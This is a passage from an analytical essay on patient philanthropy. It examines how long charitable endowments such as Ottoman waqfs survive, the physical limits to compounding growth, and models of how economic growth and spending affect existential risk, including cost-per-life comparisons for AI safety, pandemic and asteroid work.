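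A donor can't assume that a fund will earn what a successful stock market has earned. American shares have returned over 7% a year for the past century, but shareholders in Russia, Germany and Argentina suffered enormous losses, and some lost everything. The economists Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann compared 39 stock markets between 1921 and 1996. Leaving out dividends, American shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over a century, the first rate multiplies money by 67 and the second by about 2.

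Gwern takes the research on failed markets to imply a return of around 2%. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell said he avoids the 7% figure in his own examples for the same reason. But he thought a patient fund might beat the average because it can hold its investments through long slumps, and a large one can buy investments that small savers can't, as American university endowments have done. A donor who lowers the expected return to account for collapsed markets should not count the same collapses again in the hazard rate.

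### Waqfs, monasteries and foundations

The largest body of evidence on survival comes from the Islamic waqf, a trust that a property owner set up under religious law to provide a stated service forever. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) reports that about 20,000 waqfs were operating in the Ottoman Empire at the end of the 18th century, with a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. In 1923 they held three-quarters of Turkey's arable land. By comparison, *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) puts private philanthropy in premodern Western Europe at no more than 1% of private wealth. But not all waqf wealth was charitable. Many founders wanted mainly to protect their property from the sultan, and family waqfs paid most of their income to the founder's relatives.

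Religion protected waqfs fairly well until the 19th century. In the two and a half centuries before 1517, six Mamluk rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized hundreds of waqf villages in the 1470s, but his son gave them back. In the 19th century, newly independent Greece expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country, and modernising governments in the Middle East nationalised vast properties. Kuran argues that by then waqfs had lost much of their legitimacy because their founders' rules prevented them from adapting to a changing economy.

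The waqfs' own managers had already done much damage. In 14th-century Shiraz, corrupt managers had taken over nearly all the assets of 500 waqfs. In 1552 the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem with 26 villages. She defined its beneficiaries so vaguely that by the 18th century some of the city's richest families were drawing an income from it, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto its payroll.

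Rigid rules weakened cash waqfs, which lent money instead of owning land. Founders typically fixed the interest rate, so when market rates rose, managers could borrow from their own waqf and lend the money on at a profit. Only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century. If their risk of failure was constant, it was about 1.6% a year. This is little evidence of how well a fund can compound, since waqfs existed to spend their income, not reinvest it.

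Some medieval endowments have lasted. Merton College, Oxford, whose statutes were written in 1264, is still open. Kuran cites a legal scholar who thinks those statutes could have served as a waqf deed if they had been in Arabic. Gwern notes that the Catholic Church, including its monasteries, owned something like a quarter of England before the Crown expropriated it, even though property there was otherwise unusually secure. In Japan, the warlord Oda Nobunaga crushed Buddhist monasteries that had become political and military powers. Gwern knows of no endowed institution that survives from the Greco-Roman world of 1,900 years ago.

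Trammell made a cursory survey of institutions founded over the past thousand years, most of them in the last few centuries. For those that were meant to last and had fairly clear values, he gave a "very tentative" estimate of 0.5% a year for the combined rate of expropriation and value drift, which corresponds to staying on course for about 200 years. For example, medieval religious orders often began with vows of poverty and were living in palaces two centuries later. Reformers would then start a stricter branch, but the money stayed with the old one. Trammell left out family trusts, which have tended to do badly, because he didn't think a large modern foundation would resemble them. His estimate of the rate may well be too low, since it is easier to find records of institutions that lasted.

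Over a century, the three estimates lead to very different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting a century | Expected value of $1 at 2% | Expected value of $1 at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Institutions meant to last | 0.5% | 61% | $4.39 | $80 |
| Ottoman cash waqfs | 1.6% | 20% | $1.45 | $26 |
| Businesses and organisations generally | 4.5% | 1% | $0.07 | $1.32 |

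Cases where a fund drifts from its founder's purpose are harder to count than confiscations. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, has lasted about 400 years and may now have more money than it can spend on them. Whether that counts as success depends on whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or about the most visible poverty of the time. Purposes can also go out of fashion. Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* argues that modern ethics has excluded almost all the supernatural beings that people used to care about. Few modern trustees would think a yearly mass for a medieval donor's soul was a good use of money.

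*The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* uses American tax returns to study foundations that outlive their donors. It finds that a foundation's administrative costs, relative to its grants, rise by about 12% as soon as the last living donor dies. This suggests that managers become less careful with the money when no donor is watching, but the added cost is small compared with the loss from expropriation.

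### Whether the law permits it

Courts have long resisted letting the dead control property. Dukeminier and Krier (2003), in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, write that the Rule against Perpetuities was the chief limit on such control for more than two centuries. The rule restricts how far into the future an owner can tie up property by naming successive beneficiaries. By 2003, at least seventeen American jurisdictions had abolished it for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts, mostly in response to a federal tax on wealth that skips a generation. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, says that such trusts are growing rapidly and get far too little attention.

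Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's remark that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. This seems too strong for the United States, where, according to *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, the law encourages foundations to exist forever and to save rather than spend. But the law also requires them to pay out at least about 5% a year, so a large foundation earning 5% can last indefinitely without growing.

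A commenter on Hanson's argument suggested escaping the law by writing a fund's rules into a network like Bitcoin, which no government controls. Someone replied that such networks depend on cryptographic hash functions for security, and no hash function has yet lasted even a century.

### What the failures are evidence of

In his 2020 paper, Trammell objected to Gwern's use of these failures, suggesting that the founders of many vanished charities may not have wanted them to last forever. Gwern wrote a rebuttal, and his argument seems stronger on this point. People don't build temples or monasteries expecting them to close in two hundred years, donors often asked for prayers until the Second Coming, and a waqf was perpetual by definition. Few of these institutions closed because their founders had planned an end date.

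Trammell and Gwern also disagreed about how much can be inferred from thousands of failed waqfs. Trammell imagined a region where a wave of expropriation, such as a conquest, has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year and destroys every fund when it comes. Any one fund then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If someone split a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs and saw that none survived, they might conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion, even though they had observed only one event. Gwern replied that the real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, so the failure of all of them would be valid evidence about how durable waqfs are. He said correlation would widen the margin of error but not change the estimated percentage. Trammell answered that he had never meant that the waqfs were split, only that any number of correlated closures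 is compatible with a low yearly risk.

Trammell is right that the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent waves of expropriation, not the number of funds. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the record consists of six regions, each of which lost all its old endowments within a thousand years. If the yearly chance of a wave is 0.5%, as Trammell estimates, there is a 96% probability that all six regions would suffer one in that time, so the record fits his estimate well. It fits a yearly chance of 5% just as well. At 0.1%, the probability is only 6%, so the record is evidence against funds being as safe as Hanson's argument needs. Many funds also failed without any conquest. Embezzlement and fixed interest rates destroyed waqfs one at a time, and this risk adds to the risk of expropriation.

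Splitting a fund among ten trustees in the same country protects it from a dishonest trustee but not from a revolution, because a revolution would affect all ten at once. Spreading the money across several countries gives some protection from both.

Gwern also argued that the hazard rises with a fund's size, because large fortunes become corrupt and attract people who want to seize them. His main examples are the English church and the Japanese monasteries. Trammell countered that small owners are expropriated too, as in pogroms. In the interview, Wiblin proposed dividing a fund in two whenever it became conspicuous. Trammell added that a bigger fund can afford better lawyers and more research on how to keep its trustees honest, but he wasn't sure whether these advantages outweighed the hazards of size.

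If Gwern is right, holding a fund longer eventually stops raising its expected value. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 1% a year and rises by one percentage point each time the fund grows tenfold. After about 180 years, a fund that earns 5% a year would be nearly 6,000 times its original size, and its risk of failure would cancel out its returns. Holding the money any longer would lower its expected value. But staying small doesn't guarantee survival. Most cash waqfs were small, and four in five of them still failed within a century.

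We can't tell from these cases how great the risk to a fund will be from now on. Shulman thought that the risk of expropriation had declined strikingly, especially in advanced societies. Gwern doubted this, citing the Middle East and the nuclear powers, and another commenter expected governments to seize more as their spending grew. Founders can foresee and plan for some of the dangers of the next ten years, but not those of the year 3240, and advanced AI might change property rights long before then.

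### Physical limits to growth

A reader of Hanson's argument compared an economy to a tree to explain what is wrong with extending a growth rate over 12,000 years. A southern red oak grows about 1.25 feet a year, but nobody expects one to reach 15,000 feet in that time. The height of a tree depends on many things besides its current growth rate, and so does the size of an economy.

Energy is one limit on growth. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rose by 2% a year, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 460 years and the entire output of the Sun after about 1,500. People might keep growing richer on the same energy by using it better, as they often have, but they would have to get enormously better at this to keep 2% growth going for another ten thousand years.

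They could also spread to other stars, though no faster than light. After t years, they could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume grows in proportion to t³, so its growth rate is 3/t a year, which is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.025% in year 12,000. A fixed interest rate can stay above a fixed hazard forever, but this growth rate eventually falls below any fixed hazard. If a fund's real value rises only as fast as the sphere's volume, its growth rate falls below a 1% annual hazard after 300 years and a 0.1% hazard after 3,000, and from then on waiting lowers the expected value.

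If people in 12,000 years could use the output of 400 billion stars like the Sun, they would have about 10^25 times as much energy as we use now. That is roughly every star in the galaxy, including many too far away for light from Earth to reach in that time. Even if wealth rose in proportion to energy and a fund that started with $1,000 came to own all of it, the fund would have grown only about 10^36-fold. For it to grow 10^103-fold, as it would with compound interest, each unit of energy would also have to become 10^67 times as valuable.

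For a fund with a 1% hazard, this ceiling lowers the expected value of a dollar after 12,000 years from 7 × 10^50 dollars to about 10^-17. Hanson's single allowance of 1 in 1,000 would still leave an expected 10^33 dollars, so the case for waiting 12,000 years depends entirely on the chance that some institution will be almost perfectly safe for that whole time.

A fund meant to pay out in 200 years would stay far below all of these limits, since it would grow only 52-fold at 2% a year. Its chance of lasting that long is about 37% if the hazard is 0.5% a year, and 4% at the rate cash waqfs faced.

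## Whether more capital and faster growth help the far future

If a government seizes a charitable fund, the factories that the fund helped pay for keep running. So a donor who distrusts future trustees might still save, hoping to leave later generations a richer world no matter who ends up owning the capital.

### What a saver adds to the world

One of Hanson's readers asked him whether someone who makes $1,000 in financial markets has caused the world to create $1,000 of resources it would otherwise lack. The reader suggested that this might happen because people either consume or invest, and a charitable fund shifts the balance towards investing. In this account, the fund also comes to control more of the world's resources, but it gives up that control when it pays out, and the extra output remains. Hanson answered only that economists almost always mean real resources and not just money,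 which doesn't settle how much a saver adds.

The effect depends largely on what the fund buys. If it lends to someone who spends the money on consumption, the borrower pays the interest by consuming less later, and nobody produces more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a similar point in the comments on GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future*. He wrote that much of the interest on a long investment may compensate lenders for waiting and so represent no new value.

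If the fund instead pays for machinery that nobody else would have bought, the interest comes from what the machinery produces. Suppose $1,000 of machinery adds $70 a year to output after wear and tear, and the government takes $20 of this in tax. The fund then earns 5%, while the world as a whole gains 7%. The better equipment also raises workers' wages slightly, but the owners of other machines lose about as much as the workers gain.

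The world's return can also be lower than the fund's. When a fund buys shares, it pushes up their price, which lowers the return other people can expect and leads some of them to save less. If they invest $600 less for every $1,000 the fund puts in (an illustrative figure), only $400 of new machinery is added. That machinery raises output by $28 a year, while the fund still collects $50. A fund's own growth is therefore a poor measure of how much richer it has made everyone else.

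Capital also lasts only while somebody keeps replacing it. A machine that loses 5% of its value each year has less than 1% left after a century. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, illustrates how rarely families keep reinvesting. A $1,000 theft in 1850, compounded at 7% a year, would become a debt of about $35 million by 2005, yet the victim's descendants would almost certainly not have been multimillionaires without the theft. Scientific discoveries don't wear out this way, so the better case for enriching the far future rests on growth in knowledge and productivity.

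### Growth as a gift to later generations

Cowen, an economist, noticed that people who want governments to give more weight to the future usually also want more state spending on education, infrastructure and the environment. He thinks concern for the distant future should make people more supportive of markets, innovation and economic growth. Market reforms sometimes increase suffering at first, but their benefits build up over generations. A free society is better than a totalitarian one today, and he expects the difference in welfare to be much larger in a hundred years.

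Suppose a painful reform raises growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. After a century, incomes are 63% higher than they would have been. A government that discounts at 5% a year divides that benefit by about 130 and may well decide against the reform. With no discounting, that benefit and the benefits to every later generation count in full. Cowen adds that people not yet born can't vote or bid in today's markets, and that politicians often look no further than the next election.

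The people who benefit from the reform will be richer than the people who pay for it. At 2% growth, they will have seven times our income even without the reform. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income (η = 1), a 63% rise in income does each of them as much good as it would do us. It does them only a seventh as much good if the value of a dollar falls with the square of income (η = 2).

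Cowen's argument also works best if the reform makes people richer than they would ever become without it. If incomes eventually reach a ceiling set by physics or by a lack of anything left to discover, the reform only gets people there earlier.

### Reaching the same future sooner

Beckstead's distinction between speeding up progress and changing its trajectory applies to capital and growth. Edison sped up progress, because somebody else would have invented a light bulb a little later if he had not. The men who wrote the American constitution changed the trajectory, because others would have made different choices and theirs still bind governments.

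In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how well things are going at each time. Faster progress shifts the curve to the left. If humanity's end date stays the same, a one-year shift removes a year at today's standard of living and adds a year at the final standard.

Bostrom compared the value of faster progress with the value of a higher chance of survival. If humanity could last a billion years and each year is worth the same, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. Any delay shorter than that would be worth accepting to gain the one point. Getting everything a decade early is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. If humanity could last only a million years, one point of survival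 is worth 10,000 years of delay, which is still longer than recorded history.

On these numbers, the direct benefit of reaching the future sooner hardly matters to someone who cares about the far future. But if growth changes the chance of survival even slightly, that effect could be enormous. Brian Tomasik, commenting on GiveWell's post, said that how soon the future arrives matters only insofar as it affects the quality of that future. Karnofsky believes that making people generally richer and more capable reduces the risk of global catastrophe.

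Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, points out that even the small direct benefit depends on what ends humanity. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come on the same date however fast people progressed. But if some future invention inevitably destroys humanity, faster progress also brings that invention forward. Advancing progress by one year would then leave humanity with the same history minus a year, with nothing to replace it.

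Ord suggests one way the case for progress could still hold. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones and the end date is fixed, a one-year advance gains ten units of value and loses one. If the advance also brings the end date forward by a year, it loses one unit and gains nothing. Advancing progress then has positive expected value if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed.

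Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he accepts that it may be better than standing still. The request *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* received only one answer, which cited work by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. In that work, faster growth changes how long humanity spends in danger, a possibility Ord also mentions.

### Why faster growth might make extinction less likely

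Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the technologies people have. The total risk is

cumulative risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−cumulative risk). If the cumulative risk is 0.4, humanity has a 67% chance. Doubling the speed of progress halves the years spent at every level, which cuts the cumulative risk to 0.2 and raises the chance to 82%.

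In this model, if technology froze today with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast growth is, so faster growth can't make survival less likely.

Why should the hazard rate ever fall? Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that richer people will pay more for safety. They imagine a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up, through bans on risky technology or spending on things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

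h = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume, x is the share that they do consume, and c is a constant. Better technology raises the danger through α, and giving up consumption lowers it through β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that people could always make themselves safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

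At first people are poor, and the planner lets them consume everything while the hazard rate rises. Once they are rich enough, the planner gives up consumption for safety until the harm from giving up a little more would equal the benefit of the added safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, as pollution does in some countries as they get richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

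Survival then depends on η. If η is above 1, a 1% rise in consumption matters less and less as people get richer, while the value of staying alive levels off. The planner therefore keeps spending more on safety, and the hazard rate falls fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. If η is 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cumulative risk grows without limit. If η is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

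There is some evidence of such a change in priorities. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that rich countries have devoted a growing share of their spending and research to health, and that the cost of complying with American safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people who pay for health care or cleaner air mainly protect themselves. They may be less willing to pay to prevent extinction, since most of the benefits would go to people not yet born.

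Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with η = 1.5, growth of 2% a year, a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year, and a hazard rate of 0.1% today. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now and then declines, in the long run by 0.4% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's billion-year future, this increase is worth seven million years, while the direct benefit of arriving ten years early is only ten years.

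Even if the model is right, ordinary saving is an expensive way to get this benefit. In the simulation, growth has to move the whole world ahead by five to six days to match the reduction in risk of at least 0.001 percentage points that Greaves and MacAskill expect from spending $1 billion on AI risk. For an $80 trillion economy growing at 2% a year, that means adding about $25 billion to annual output. If $1 billion of new capital earns 7%, it adds $70 million, or about 1/350 of the amount needed. Ordinary capital would still do less even if the AI estimate were a hundred times too high.

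### When faster growth adds to the danger

The hopeful result depends on safety measures keeping up with technology. In the abstract of an earlier version, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy creates much more risk and the returns to research fall quickly. In the later model, this corresponds to α ≥ β, where people can't make themselves safer without consuming less and less.

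The model also assumes that 2% growth continues forever. With the simulation's numbers, catastrophe eventually becomes certain if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time. The resources of a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light grow only as the third power of time, so to survive indefinitely it would need something more, such as much better use of those resources or settlements too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all.

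Real governments do not behave like the planner either. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, argues in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, that markets reward dangerous capabilities more than protection against them. A country that pays for safer laboratories protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. This seems the most serious objection to relying on wealth, because extra money pays for both sides of an arms race.

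Even a sensible planner can't help if safety improves at a rate the planner can't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger rises in proportion to technology but falls with the square of elapsed time, perhaps because institutions slowly learn. People then have some chance of surviving forever if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but no chance if it grows faster than that.

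Developing a technology may also be more dangerous than having it, as when scientists run an experiment that nobody has tried before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard rate as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster progress also shortens each step, so the total risk from a step is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Doubling the speed leaves the total unchanged when ζ = 1, doubles it when ζ = 2 and cuts it by about 30% when ζ = 0.5. If all the danger comes from new experiments, stopping permanently is safest.

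A planner who responds to faster progress by spending more on safety can change this result. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which is always more than 1. But this assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, because every laboratory needs its own.

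The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, takes the paper to mean that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. But a passage the essay quotes allows for risks that rise more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in which case growth above some rate makes people less safe.

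### Faster science and engineered viruses

Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined these trade-offs for biotechnology. He imagines a donor who makes scientific institutions more effective, for example by paying for trials of better ways to award grants. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also bring forward the date when terrorists can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

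He takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were specialists, and half were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. After debating one another, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the specialists gave about 10%.

Faster science would still be worthwhile if it led to pandemics that civilisation survives. In Clancy's model, faster science does more good than harm unless the new dangers kill roughly an extra 0.15% of the population every year, about 12 million people today. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer deaths.

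The possible end of civilisation makes the case for faster growth much weaker. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figures and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. If that threshold rises in proportion as the risk falls, it is about 14,000 years under the superforecasters' figures. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future is a million years, so a donor who uses it would oppose faster science under either set of forecasts.

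That conclusion holds only if faster science doesn't also end the danger sooner. Clancy considers that it might, for example through better vaccines and detection. He leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. He also describes the opposite case, in which AI companies develop the defences on their own schedule, so faster academic biology would give terrorists new weapons before anyone could stop them.

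### More time for AI safety

Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* is about how the speed of growth affects the chances of friendly AI (FAI). He regarded growth as very good in general, but saw the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought building friendly AI would take a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before, while work on unfriendly AI seemed easier to divide among many teams and to advance with more computing power. A richer world would have more researchers on both sides, but he expected them to speed up unfriendly AI more.

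Suppose friendly AI takes 30 years of work that people can't do in parallel, while unfriendly AI takes 3,000 researcher-years in any order. With 90 researchers, unfriendly AI takes 33 years, so friendly AI comes first. If growth raises the number of researchers to 150, unfriendly AI takes 20 years and comes first. This argument against faster growth is weaker for safety research that studies advanced systems directly, because that work can't start until somebody builds them.

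Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should seize or avoid chances to speed up economic growth. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy; he expected this to have very little effect and thought many ways of doing it would be risky. One commenter replied that the answer depends on why growth changes. A cold war between America and China, for example, would slow the economy but accelerate research with military uses, so dangerous AI might arrive sooner despite the slower growth.

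A model by the economist Charles Jones treats developing advanced AI as a single gamble. Its main result is that a technology that would make life permanently k times as good is worth developing as long as humanity's chance of surviving it exceeds 1/k. If the technology would make life ten times as good, any extinction risk below 90% would be acceptable. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* shows that this result holds however much one discounts the future.

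Greater wealth alone may not make life anywhere near ten times as good. If η = 2 and people now consume five times the level at which life is barely worth living, even infinite consumption would improve their lives by only 25%, so the largest acceptable risk is 20%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that in some versions of a similar model, people would prefer never to develop AI of this kind.

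But people could delay the technology instead of taking such a gamble at once or giving it up forever. Ord notes that those most worried about AI usually want to develop it more slowly and carefully. For a donor who does not discount the future, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. In Bostrom's billion-year future, waiting fifty years is worth it if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than five millionths of a percentage point.

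Donors can also advance some kinds of progress relative to others, such as better institutions relative to more powerful weapons, which Ord calls differential progress. He warns that if advancing everything would do harm but advancing some things would do good, advancing the rest must do more harm than advancing everything. A donor who saves through a broad index fund can't make that distinction, because the fund buys shares both in companies that create new dangers and in companies that protect against them.

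## The case for reducing existential risk

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, begins with this comparison and then disputes a conclusion many people draw from it.

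The two wars would also have different effects on anything a donor had left for later generations. After the first war, survivors could rebuild the factories, and a fund that had kept its money safe could help them. After the second, the same fund would be worthless because no one would be left to use it. If a donor raised humanity's chance of surviving from 80% to 81%, every fund, factory and sea wall meant for later generations would become 1.25% more valuable in expectation. A larger fund improves humanity's chance of surviving only if its trustees spend the money on that goal.

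This asymmetry doesn't determine how to spend a dollar. If money couldn't change the odds of survival, leaving an inheritance would still do some good, but spending to reduce risk would do none.

### The argument and its premises

Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill later gave a more rigorous argument that they think survives many departures from utilitarianism. Applied to a donor, it has four premises:

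1. The future may hold vastly more lives than the present.
2. A life counts the same no matter when the person lives.
3. Money spent now can lower the chance of losing those future lives.
4. A donor who can't be sure of the outcome should choose the option with the highest expected value.

If all four are true, the best ways of reducing existential risk do far more good than the best ways of helping people alive now.

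Greaves and MacAskill defend the first premise using expected numbers, so they don't need to predict how long humanity will last. A small chance of a very large future can matter more than the most likely outcome. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone expects ten billion people per century for a million years, allowing a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold. If biological humans settled the whole Milky Way, there might be 10^36 future lives, and more if computers can host conscious minds. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24. They also use a low estimate of 10^18 and the more familiar 10^14, which assumes that people never leave the Earth.

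Almost all moral philosophers accept the second premise, but economists are more divided. In a survey of economists who study discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because at a rate of 1% a year, a future of any length is worth no more than about a hundred years of present welfare.

One worry about the third premise is that most effects of an action fade. Greaves and colleagues answer with the example of a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind keeps moving the ball around, but if the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is like the hole, because humanity almost certainly wouldn't evolve again. Survival is also fairly persistent, though less so. An act that changes whether humanity survives could therefore matter for a very long time.

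### What the money might buy

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the benefits of spending to reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics and AI. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on its Spaceguard Survey, which had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometres across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that people with advance warning could cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size might cost another $1.2 billion, but the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is only about 1 in 150 million.

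For pandemics, they put the risk of extinction over the next century at 1 in 22,000, the geometric mean of two published estimates. They assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce this risk by one hundredth. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, although surveys of experts at the time suggested 1% to 10%. They think $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by at least one hundredth, which gives their figure of 0.001 percentage points.

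The table gives the resulting number of lives saved per $100 for each estimate of the future population.

| Spending | 10^24 lives | 10^18 lives | 10^14 lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spaceguard Survey (past) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

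Malaria nets save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the two larger population estimates, every option in the table saves more lives per dollar than nets do. On the smallest estimate, AI spending is the only option still available that does, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Nets would do as much good as AI spending only if the two percentages behind the AI figure were too high by a combined factor of 4,000.

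Even the asteroid estimates vary widely. In the same year, Greaves and colleagues cited an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. With 10^14 future lives, that comes to $400 per life. The table implies that finding the remaining asteroids would cost over $3 million per life, more than 8,000 times as much, although Greaves and MacAskill worked on both papers.

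Greaves and MacAskill treat saving for later as another way to help the far future, for example through a government fund whose purpose the constitution protects. They put the risk that later governments would misuse the money at 2% a year, well below the 7% that shares and housing have historically earned. They consider this cautious because, at 2%, a Texas school fund founded in 1854 would have had only one chance in thirty of lasting until now, and they don't know of many similar government funds that failed. But Ottoman cash waqfs failed at about 1.6% a year, so 2% looks to me realistic rather than cautious.

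The third premise is harder to reject because donors can save their money and spend it later. A critic has to show that nothing a donor can buy today would help, and also be nearly certain that nothing ever will.

### If the danger never ends

These estimates multiply a fall in near-term risk by the value of the whole future, which assumes that people who survive this century will go on surviving. Thorstad works out what happens if they remain in danger. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

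v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If someone removes the risk for this century only, people are sure to get this century and then have the same prospects as before, worth another four. The total rises from four centuries to five. The gain is one century at any level of risk. At 0.1%, for example, the total rises from 999 centuries to 1,000.

One century is still worth about ten billion lives, but that is 10,000 times less than 10^14 lives. Someone who believes the danger is high should also value a given reduction less. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains half a century if every century's risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

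Thorstad changes the model in the argument's favour. If the second century is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on, removing this century's 20% risk adds five times the value of the present century. If every century is instead equally valuable, halving the risk in every future century adds the same amount.

The result changes much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century after that. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the safe period from 80% to 100%. Humanity would survive for an average of 1,000 centuries in that period, so the gain is 200 centuries instead of one. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries, removing it in the first gains 160. If it lasts for ten, the gain is 28, and if it lasts for twenty, the gain is only 4, because humanity would very likely die out in one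 of the other nineteen.

A very long future requires later risk to be extremely low. A summary of another paper by Thorstad, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, explains that an act cannot raise humanity's chance of surviving a given period by more than the total chance that results. So if an act makes humanity a millionth of a percentage point more likely to last a billion years, humanity must then have at least that much chance of lasting so long, which requires an average risk below about two in a million per century.

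### Why the risk might fall

Some people expect humanity to become safer as it becomes wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague. He considers greater international unity as an example. Several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, so it might value safety twenty times as much. The argument needs risk to fall by a much larger factor.

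A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expects richer people to spend more on staying alive, as the planner does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Thorstad's paper leaves aside one of the main reasons for expecting the danger to be brief, which is that advanced AI might end it by giving one authority the power to control every other risk. But such an authority might also be a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

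The table shows how much this disagreement matters by keeping Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI fixed and changing only the value of survival. It assumes that $1 billion lowers this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points and that ten billion people live in each century.

| What the donor counts | Cost per life | Cost if the estimate is 100 times too high |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the 8 billion people alive now | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
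| Everyone, with a risk of 20% in every century | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Everyone, with 20% this century and 0.1% afterwards | $10 | $1,000 |
| 10^14 future lives | $1 | $100 |

If bednets save a life for every $4,000 spent, AI safety spending still does more good than bednets even if existential risk stays constant over time. But if Greaves and MacAskill also overestimate the risk reduction per dollar by a factor of 100, AI safety spending does more good only if existential risk later falls.

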